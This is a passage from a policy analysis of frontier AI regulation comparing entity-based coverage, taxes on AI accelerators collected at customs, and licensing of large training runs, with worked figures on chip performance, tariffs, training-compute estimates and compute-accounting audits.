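In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies based on their characteristics rather than on whether one of their models crosses a threshold. One trigger they suggest is a very large annual budget for AI research and development, such as $1 billion. A covered company would have duties across its whole operation, including how it protects its research secrets and uses unreleased models internally.

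Covering developers based on their spending avoids several problems with thresholds on models. A developer that makes its training more efficient remains covered as long as it keeps spending, and the law doesn't have to define what counts as a separate model. This approach also suits a limit on R&D compute. A small company that trains one large model isn't covered, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage because heavy regulation could keep such companies from competing.

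A spending trigger can also misclassify developers. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of training compute in September 2025, and its main AI product is autonomous driving. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a year's use would cost about $2.1 billion, so Tesla would pass a $1 billion trigger unless coverage also depended on the kind of AI a company builds. A developer that copies the leaders, meanwhile, might reach a dangerous capability on a budget well below $1 billion. The agency would also need an accounting definition of AI research, which is hard to write for the same reasons that capability research is hard to define.

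California's SB 53 places its strictest duties only on developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue over the previous calendar year. The revenue test can therefore only reduce the number of developers covered. It spares small companies the cost of a full risk framework, and it counts affiliates' revenue so that a large company can't avoid the duties by using a small subsidiary.

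Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can train, though. At the rental price in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million. A startup that has raised $1 billion and sells nothing could pay for nine such runs and still fall below the revenue threshold. SB 53's lighter duties would still apply to it, but a licensing law that copied the revenue test would let it train without a license. A test based on R&D spending or money raised would close this gap.

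### Narrowing the chip tax

A legislature can target a chip tax more narrowly at frontier developers in several ways, and each requires the tax agency to know more about the buyers.

The simplest way to narrow a chip tax is a performance floor, which exempts slower chips. The agency needs only the manufacturer's specifications to apply it, although the legislature has to define a taxable chip carefully. A floor exempts people who buy gaming cards and laptops, but a drug company or university that needs the same fast accelerators as OpenAI still pays the tax.

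An exempt quantity helps those buyers if they own their chips. Suppose each buyer can acquire 10,000 H100-equivalents a year tax-free. The seller can't work out the tax alone, because the buyer may have used up its allowance with another seller or through an affiliate, so the agency has to keep a running total for every group of related companies. Renters get no benefit, so a university that rents 100 chips from Microsoft pays a price that reflects Microsoft's tax, while a company that buys 9,000 H100s in a year pays no tax.

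Rebates can cover users who rent chips. Everyone pays the tax at first, and users with an exempt purpose, such as academic research, claim it back. A cloud company would have to certify how many chip-hours each claimant rented and how much tax the price included. A rebate for inference would be much harder to verify than one for universities, because it requires proof of what the chips did, while a university only has to prove who it is, which is fairly easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, and developers also run finished models to write training data for new ones. Much of this work looks the same on a chip as serving customers.

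Congress could also make the tax rate rise with the number of chips a buyer already owns. Suppose the rate were 10 percent for companies with up to 1 million H100-equivalents and 40 percent beyond that. Google, which has about 5 million, would pay 40 percent on every new chip, including chips it uses to rank advertisements. OpenAI owns very few and could buy its first million at 10 percent, so the tax would encourage it to buy chips instead of renting them without encouraging it to use fewer.

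To avoid this, the law could count the chips a company controls, whether it owns or rents them. The agency would then need every large cloud company's rental contracts and would have to track changes to them. In 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had built and used itself, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A tax paid once at purchase can't be adjusted when chips pass to another user, so a rate based on control would work better as an annual charge. The tax agency would then be collecting much the same records as a licensing agency, and the tax would have lost a good part of its administrative advantage.

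### Five imaginary buyers

To compare the mistakes, suppose five organizations buy accelerators in the same year at $30,000 each, and the government wants to restrain only the two developing frontier AI. It considers a flat 20 percent tax, the same tax with each buyer's first 50,000 chips exempt, and a license requirement for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

| Buyer | Chips bought | Largest run (FLOP) | Frontier developer? | Flat tax | Tax with exemption | License required? |
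|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 200,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | $1,200 million | $900 million | Yes |
| Efficient laboratory | 60,000 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | $360 million | $60 million | No |
| Advertising company | 150,000 | 5 × 10^24 | No | $900 million | $600 million | No |
| Weather company | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | $240 million | $0 | Yes |
| University | 2,000 | 10^23 | No | $12 million | $0 | No |
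| **Wrongly covered** | | | | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrongly missed** | | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tax with an exemption produces the fewest mistakes, but its advantage over the flat tax looks smaller in dollars. The two laboratories' share of the total tax rises only from 58 to 62 percent, because the advertising company is too big for the exemption to help it much. The exemption also cuts the efficient laboratory's bill by five-sixths, though that laboratory still has some reason to buy fewer chips because it pays $6,000 in tax on each additional one.

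The result depends on the details. If the university rents its 2,000 chips from a large cloud company, it pays the tax through higher prices, and the tax wrongly covers two buyers despite the exemption. If the exempt quantity is 70,000 chips, the efficient laboratory pays nothing. Lowering the license threshold to 5 × 10^25 would cover that laboratory without adding another mistake among these five, but many more models in the real market fall between the two thresholds.

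The mistakes also differ in their consequences and in whether anyone can fix them. The weather company pays $240 million under the flat tax but can still train its model, whereas a licensing agency would charge it no tax but could refuse to let it train. An agency that sees the model is harmless can approve it quickly, but a tax collector can't excuse the advertising company unless the law provides a rebate. The efficient laboratory is harder to deal with under a license, because it falls below the threshold and never has to apply.

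## Collecting a tax on accelerators at the factory or the port

An accelerator changes hands several times before anyone uses it, and Congress could tax any of these transfers. It could collect the tax from the chip's designer, the foundry that fabricates the chip, the company that builds it into a server, or the importer. Importers come closest to the ideal group to tax, which would handle every accelerator bound for American data centers, know how fast each one is, and be subject to US law.

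### Who could pay the tax

There are only a few major designers, and they know what their chips can do. But Nvidia may sell a chip in Taiwan to a Taiwanese server maker whose customer is in Finland. Congress could tax US designers on their worldwide sales, which would cover chips in foreign data centers. Foreign designers wouldn't pay, though, and American ones would have a reason to move their sales offices or headquarters abroad.

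A tax on foundries would cover chips from many designers, including companies like Google that design chips for their own use, but most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where the US can't easily collect a tax. Foundries also charge far less for the silicon than Nvidia charges for the finished accelerator, so the same percentage tax would raise much less money.

Server assemblers know how many accelerators are in each machine and often who ordered it, but many of their factories are in Taiwan and Mexico. Their servers enter the United States through an importer of record, the company legally responsible for declaring a shipment and paying the duty. Importers already file these declarations and post bonds that guarantee payment, so the United States would collect most of the tax from them.

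A tax on imports alone would miss chips made in the United States, such as those from TSMC's Arizona plant. It would encourage companies to move production to the US without encouraging them to use fewer chips. A chip tax would therefore need to apply at the same rate to the first domestic sale of US-made chips.

### Customs entries and excise returns

Importers describe their goods with a code from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of products and duty rates, and add a second code for many special tariffs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists nine such codes for the 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that began in January 2026. One is for products that owe the duty, another is for products that don't meet the technical definition, and seven are for exempt uses. Customs could add codes for a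 chip tax in the same way. Importers normally deposit the estimated duty within ten working days of the goods' release, and customs can correct the amount later.

Domestic manufacturers would use the Internal Revenue Service's excise tax system instead. Companies that owe federal excise taxes report them every quarter on Form 720 and usually deposit the money twice a month. Some also register with the IRS to buy or sell goods tax-free for approved purposes, such as further manufacturing. Under a chip tax, a registered server maker could buy untaxed accelerators from an American plant and pay the tax when it sold the finished servers, so no chip would be taxed twice.

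Congress could have the tax on imported accelerators collected at the border or through the importer's tax returns, and existing excises use both methods. Customs collects the federal excise on imported wine along with the duty, while an importer of truck tires reports the tax on a quarterly return. Collecting the accelerator tax at the border would be safer because a newly formed importer could disappear before its first return was due. The IRS could still handle registration and refunds.

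### Which chips are taxable

A list of product names would quickly go out of date, so the law needs a technical definition. US export controls supply one called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP at that bit length is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives almost the same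 result. A chip's official TPP is the highest result across the bit lengths it supports.

The strictest category of the export controls covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. This second test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 16,000 into four equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 4,000, below the first cutoff, but its density would still be 20. The designer would need at least eleven parts to get below 1,600, and connecting that many chips would make the system slower and use more power.

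A chip tax could also copy the export rules' burden of proof by requiring any company that wants an exemption to supply the evidence. Under the export rules, a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is in the strictest category unless, for example, an approved designer certifies its performance or an approved packaging company certifies that the processor has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

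### A percentage of price or a charge for performance

The table compares a 20 percent tax with a charge of $0.38 per point of TPP. Either would raise about $6,000 from a $30,000 H100. The speeds in the last two rows are roughly those of Nvidia's B200 and RTX 4090, and all the prices are illustrative.

| Chip | Declared value | TPP | 20% tax | $0.38 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator bought from a designer | $30,000 | 15,824 | $6,000 | $6,013 |
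| Equally fast chip designed in-house | $10,000 | 15,824 | $2,000 | $6,013 |
| Newer, faster accelerator | $40,000 | 36,000 | $8,000 | $13,680 |
| Gaming card | $1,600 | 5,285 | $320 | $2,008 |

The charge per TPP point suits the aim of restraining computation better. It doesn't depend on the invoice price, so related companies can't reduce it by underpricing sales to each other. But it would more than double the cost of the gaming card, which exceeds the 4,800 cutoff, so Congress would have to exempt consumer cards or accept that increase for some gamers. TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can answer requests.

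A fixed tax per machine would be a poor compromise. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. A fixed tax on each unit would have raised slightly less in 2025 than in 2019, although the machines were worth much more.

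### Servers, in-house chips and hardware already installed

Many accelerators arrive inside servers, so a tax on loose chips alone would be easy to avoid. The existing US tariff on Chinese semiconductors has this gap because it doesn't apply to products that contain the chips, according to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*. The January 2026 tariff does cover such products, and importers owe 25 percent of the whole product's declared value, including the ordinary processors, memory and metal case. They can reduce such a tax by shipping some of these parts separately. If the tax applied only to the accelerators' share of the price, the importer would have to split the invoice price between the chips and the other parts, and would benefit from assigning the chips a low price. With a charge per point, customs needs only the model and number of accelerators.

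A chip that a company designs for itself may never have a market price. When a manufacturer uses a taxable product instead of selling it, existing excise law generally treats the use as a sale and bases the tax on the price of similar goods. Customs valuation instead starts with what the importer paid the foreign manufacturer and leaves out design work done in the United States, so a chip designed in California can enter at little more than its manufacturing cost, as in the second row of the table. A percentage tax at the border could give Google, which relies mostly on its own TPUs, a large advantage over companies that buy from Nvidia.

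The charge per point removes that advantage but requires a reliable measure of the speed of a chip that may have no public datasheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company to have an independent US laboratory confirm the performance of certain chips before exporting them to China, and allows the laboratory to test a sample from each batch. A tax agency could require the same test for in-house chips.

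Chips already in data centers would escape a tax on new sales, and buyers would hurry to import more before the law took effect. Congress can discourage stockpiling with a floor-stocks tax, a one-time charge on inventory held when the tax begins, as it did for ozone-depleting chemicals. Taxing accelerators already in use would be harder because the IRS would need a register of them. But exempting old chips would matter less each year. If total compute tripled annually, they would provide a third of it after one year and a ninth after two.

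Later sales within the country should be exempt from the tax, or the same chip would be taxed each time it changed hands. The seller would need to pass on proof that the tax was paid, such as a record tied to the chip's serial number. Importers would pay the tax on used accelerators just as they would on new ones.

### The tariff of January 2026

The closest thing to a US chip tax is the 25 percent tariff that took effect on January 15, 2026. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) bases the tariff on a finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. The tariff's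 stated aims include more domestic production and faster AI innovation, which is nearly the opposite of what a tax meant to slow AI would aim for.

The annex that the White House published with the proclamation covers only two very narrow bands of chips. The first includes Nvidia's H200 and spans a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes AMD's MI325X and spans a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but falls outside because its memory is slower. The B200 falls outside because it is too fast. A tax meant to restrain frontier AI would need to cover every chip above a minimum speed.

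Exemptions narrow the tariff further, covering US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. A facility counts as a data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That is enough to run nearly 80,000 H100s, not counting the power for cooling, so the exemption favors the sites most useful for frontier training. The owner of a smaller data center must qualify for another exemption or pay the tariff.

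Chips bound for China are the main ones left to tax. Under export rules issued the same week, H200-class chips can be approved for China, case by case, only if they are tested in a US laboratory and then shipped from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first pass through US customs. Importers also can't claim drawback on the tariff, a refund often available for goods they later export. The tariff therefore works much like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, as Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* argues. Even some of these chips may enter duty-free under a trade deal that rewards Taiwanese companies for building factories in the United States.

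Within the United States, the tariff has barely affected the AI boom. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026, largely without paying the tariff. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have been $35.8 billion, though many were probably outside the two bands anyway.

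The data-center exemption has been in doubt since the summer. The Commerce Department was due to give the president an update on the market for these chips by July 1. It had not published one by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. CCIA wrote in October that the exemption was still under review and that the administration was reportedly preparing a broader tariff that would include servers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that companies committed to US manufacturing would be exempt from a broad tariff, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Separate tariffs proposed in November to target foreign overproduction leave out semiconductors and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*.

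In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed an excise tax on data centers rather than accelerators (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*).

### One shipment from invoice to payment

Suppose a cloud company imports 100 servers from Mexico for $320,000 each, and each server contains eight H200s worth $30,000 each. The invoice totals $32 million, including $24 million for the 800 accelerators. Under the current tariff, the importer first classifies the servers as processing units under subheading 8471.50. It then checks the H200's TPP of 15,824 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second against the two bands and finds that the servers are covered.

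Next, if the servers are going to a data center that meets the 100-megawatt test, the importer enters code 9903.79.03 and owes nothing. If no exemption applies, it enters 9903.79.01 and owes $8 million. A chip tax would add another line to the same declaration, and the amount would depend on the tax base Congress chose.

| Charge on the shipment | Calculation | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Current tariff, large US data center | 0% | $0 |
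| Current tariff, no exemption | 25% × $32 million | $8,000,000 |
| Chip tax on whole servers | 20% × $32 million | $6,400,000 |
| Chip tax on accelerators only | 20% × $24 million | $4,800,000 |
| Chip tax per point of TPP | 800 × 15,824 × $0.38 | $4,810,496 |

If customs releases the servers on Monday, March 1, the importer must pay the tax by March 15. If the IRS collected the tax instead, the importer would include the shipment in its first-quarter return, due on April 30, and would normally have deposited most of the money by then. A university that later rented some of the servers could claim any rebate the law offered to renters.

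### Smuggling and false declarations

Most evidence about chip smuggling concerns China, where US export controls block many sales. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports and other indirect evidence. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year, close to Grunewald and Fist's median.

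These figures are a poor guide to how many companies would evade a US tax. Smugglers can charge buyers in China a high premium because those buyers may be unable to get the chips legally. A US buyer could get them legally by paying the tax, and evading a 20 percent tax would save it at most $6,000 on a $30,000 chip. A company that evaded the tax on the 20,000 chips it needs for a frontier cluster would also risk criminal charges, the loss of Nvidia's technical support and trouble with its auditors. Even if 140,000 chips a year escaped the tax, the lost revenue would be $840 million, about 1 percent of what the tax would raise on Nvidia's data-center sales at their latest quarterly rate.

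False paperwork is probably a bigger danger. An importer could understate the price, report a slower chip or claim an exempt use. Customs' guidance on the January tariff gives a code for each exemption but doesn't list the documents that would prove a shipment qualifies. A tax with few exemptions would leave customs less to check. Customs could also compare importers' declarations with designers' sales records, since every H200 in a declared shipment should appear in Nvidia's accounts.

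### Data centers abroad

A company can legally avoid the tax by putting its accelerators in another country and using them over the internet. This is a much larger gap than smuggling. Google committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure in Finland in September 2026, and the following month Amazon's cloud business announced €18 billion of investment in Germany, partly for data centers, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*. No chip tax existed then, but both companies could place more of their new chips at such sites if Congress created one.

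Comparing the tax with the cost of electricity gives a rough measure of the incentive to locate abroad. If an accelerator and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts for four years, or about 52,600 kilowatt-hours, avoiding a $6,000 tax would save 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. US industrial customers paid an average of roughly 8 cents in 2024. A foreign site could therefore have much more expensive electricity and still be cheaper overall, though construction delays or power shortages abroad could keep a company at home.

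CCIA, an industry group that opposes the tariff, estimates that a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors and servers would raise the cost of building US data centers by 15.6 percent and put $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk. The estimate doesn't separate chips that companies would install elsewhere from chips they would never buy. An earlier version counted projects that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere. The cancelled and delayed projects might slow frontier AI, but those built elsewhere would mostly just change where developers train their models.

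President Trump threatened to close off this route on November 20, 2026. He said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, because he wants the facilities and jobs in the United States. He gave no rate or starting date and had not yet told his officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

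Export controls already give the government some information about chips abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP). About 760 H200s exceed that amount, and the rule combines the totals of linked data centers. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the five-country requirement, but their suppliers must report the transactions.

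Congress could use similar reports to tax American companies on chips that they or their subsidiaries buy abroad. A developer could still avoid the tax by renting chips from a foreign cloud company, so the law would also have to tax rented computing time. The tax agency would again need cloud companies' rental records. A license that applied to every training run by an American developer, wherever the chips were, would cover rented chips without an added provision.

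## Counting training compute and running a license

Customs officers can tax an accelerator without knowing how it will be used, but a licensing agency has to find out how many operations a training run will take, check the figure, and judge whether the developer should go ahead. It has to do much of this before training starts, because a large cluster can cross a threshold quickly. Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic agreed to rent in 2026, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

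### Forecasting the size of a run

Developers and regulators can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the design of the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes around three times as much compute per token as inference, which is the ratio Epoch AI gives in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. By this formula, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

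Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, counting the full trillion overstates its training compute tenfold.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model generates many answers and is then trained on some of them. Pre-training a model with 500 billion parameters on 27 trillion tokens uses 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the California and New York threshold. Generating 20 trillion tokens of practice answers, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on 5 trillion of those tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, adds another 1.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so a law with that threshold covers the model only if it counts reinforcement learning.

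The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves during training. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second at 16-bit precision. With 40 percent utilization, the calculation for 10^26 FLOP is:

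1. 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip
2. 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds = 3.42 × 10^19 FLOP per day for each chip
3. 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) = 2.9 million chip-days

That is roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. The earlier example of 20,000 accelerators for 116 days used a faster chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second.

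Utilization is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to know. At 30 percent, the same 29,000 chips would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and at 50 percent they would perform 1.25 × 10^26. A regulator who knows only the number of chips and the dates can't tell whether the run crossed the threshold. The regulator can still rule some runs out, because even at full speed H100s need 1.17 million chip-days to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, the chip's peak speed roughly doubles, so that minimum falls by roughly half.

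European regulators already work with estimates like these. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the EU counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 describe both methods and let developers choose how to estimate, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads to a notification and some testing, but under a license it could decide whether a run was legal.

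### Giving notice

The simplest way to handle the uncertainty is to require notice well below the level that requires approval. With a license threshold of 10^26 and a possible error of 30 percent, for example, developers could have to give notice of any run they expected to exceed 7 × 10^25. The notice would state the planned number of parameters and tokens, the chips and their locations, the starting date and the developer's estimate of total compute.

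Developers have most of this information early, because they must reserve chips and prepare data months ahead. But they may extend a run that is going well or add more reinforcement learning after seeing the first results. An approval should therefore state a maximum number of operations, and the developer should have to apply again before exceeding it. In the 100-day example, the cluster adds 10^24 FLOP a day, so a run approved for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would reach its limit ten days after crossing the threshold.

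The EU's two-week notice period would be too long for a license. A developer that started training on a cluster as big as Colossus 1 when the period began could reach 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the notice was due. A licensing law would need a deadline before training starts.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a developer as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a model above 10^26 operations. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the largest developers already have staff who prepare filings for regulators.

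### Checking the count

No single organization holds all the evidence about a training run. The developer has the most detailed records but also the strongest reason to underreport the compute used, so the agency has to compare its records with those kept by others.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs, code and data records | Developer | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours and stages of training | Whether the records are complete |
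| Rental and billing records | Cloud company | Who used how many chips, and when | What the customer ran on them |
| Electricity use | Utility and data-center owner | Whether the cluster was busy | Whether it was training or answering customers |
| Chip sales and locations | Chip designers, importers and data-center owners | The most compute a site could supply | How much of it went to one model |

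These records are much more useful together. Say a developer reports a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP on 29,000 H100s over 100 days. This implies utilization of 32 percent, which is low but possible. If the cloud company billed the developer for 120 days on those chips, the implied figure falls to 27 percent, and the agency should ask what else the chips were doing. The agency can also check electricity use. At the same power per chip as the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier, these chips would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling, or 88 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. A meter reading far above that suggests that the site holds more chips than the developer listed.

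Cloud companies can also prevent some violations. Before renting out a cluster big enough for a licensed run, a cloud company could verify the customer's identity and confirm its license number with the agency. Banks make similar checks before opening an account, and the cloud company wouldn't need to read the customer's code or data. The reporting level for rentals would have to be well below the license threshold because a customer can rent from several companies. Developers that own their data centers wouldn't go through this check, so the agency would have to rely more on inspections and chip records for them.

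The agency needs to know where the chips are to be sure it has counted all of a developer's computing. According to a summary by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, calls for tracking chip shipments, concentrating compute in a small number of registered data centers and inspecting them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes how governments could restrict the movement of AI hardware, modify the chips themselves to help monitor their use, or do both. A domestic license could begin with restrictions on movement, using the customs and sales records that a chip tax would also need.

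Checking a rival country's compute is harder than checking a domestic company's. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compute under an international agreement, doesn't address data centers that inspectors don't know about, although it calls the problem very important. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* questions whether checking only a model's total training FLOP would be enough in such an agreement. A national agency, unlike a foreign inspector, can demand documents, question employees under oath and prosecute people who lie, so it can get by with simpler technology.

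### Accounting for all of a developer's compute

A license for individual training runs requires one compute total for each model, but a limit on R&D compute, or on the share of compute used to improve capabilities, requires an account of everything the developer's chips do. Larsen and Dean describe how a company could keep such an account and how outsiders could check it.

First, the company records every job in a database, with the chips it used, how long it ran and who started it. For research jobs, the entry includes the code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For inference, it lists the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will help train another model. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

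Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into categories. AI systems and people share the sorting. Any research that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Idle chips and chips serving customers have their own categories. In one invented example, capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of the company's compute, serving customers takes 19 percent, and 2 percent both serves customers and produces output that the company later trains on.

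The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classed as non-capabilities work, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean suggest a sample of around 30 projects. If misclassified projects use 10 percent of the compute in this category, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will appear in the sample. If they use 2 percent, the chance is only 45 percent for a single report but nearly 100 percent over a year of fresh samples. The reader of the report must still recognize that a sampled project is misclassified.

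Larsen and Dean don't think this basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to shift or relabel their work. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. That estimate assumes that auditors have wide access to company records, that the log covers compute obtained outside the company, and that there is a workable boundary between capabilities research and everything else. The remaining risks include dishonest executives and employees who hide work from their own leaders. Larsen and Dean want companies to make the disclosures where false statements carry penalties, starting with the frameworks required by California's SB 53 and moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation.

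An error of 6 percent could matter a great deal under a tight cap. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a developer that reports using 15 percent for capabilities research might really use 21 percent, two-fifths more than a 15 percent cap would allow. If it is 6 percent of the reported amount, the true figure would be at most about 16 percent. A law would need to specify which error it tolerates and who bears the uncertainty. For instance, it could require companies to report no more than 9 percent, so that an error of 6 percentage points couldn't take them over the 15 percent cap.

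Anthropic disclosed its own compute allocation in 2026. A voluntary disclosure can show regulators which categories a company can measure, but companies can be compared only if they use the same definitions and chip conversions. Otherwise, one developer might report its coding agents' inference as ordinary internal use, while another reports it as research.

Some limits would require less sorting of compute by use. The simplest option that Lifland and colleagues propose is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Customers' bills would then provide independent evidence for much of that use. The Institute for Progress instead suggests moving resources away from particular kinds of automated AI research once that research passes a risk threshold, and toward uses such as inference and new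 applications. That would be less costly than a pause, but auditors would have to distinguish the risky research from other work.

### Assessing the developer

The agency can use an accurate count to determine who needs a license, but the law must also set a standard for who should get one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains one possible standard, although the bill uses it to assess developers' safety measures, not to decide who may train a model. Developers' precautions must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human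 oversight, or the model's escape from control.

This standard is hard to apply before training because the model doesn't exist yet. The agency could examine the developer's security, its record with earlier models and its plans for stopping if tests go badly. It could also predict the new model's abilities from those of smaller models, but abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Approving the run in stages would reduce the guesswork. For example, the agency might permit half of the planned run and require test results before the developer could complete it.

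The tests are immature even for finished models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that researchers can learn a lot by trying to make a model misbehave but can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. A licensing agency would still have to decide whether to approve each model. It could refuse nearly every developer if developers had to prove their models safe, but it could rarely refuse one if the agency had to prove a model dangerous. For a government that wants to slow AI, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the exact threshold.

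One response is to put evaluators inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes this as one of five principles for federal legislation. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. They could watch a training run develop and ask about it immediately, so an agency would be less likely to learn about a problem only from the final report. Because they would depend on the company's daily cooperation, the agency would need rules to protect their independence, such as rotating them between companies.

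### When approval would take effect

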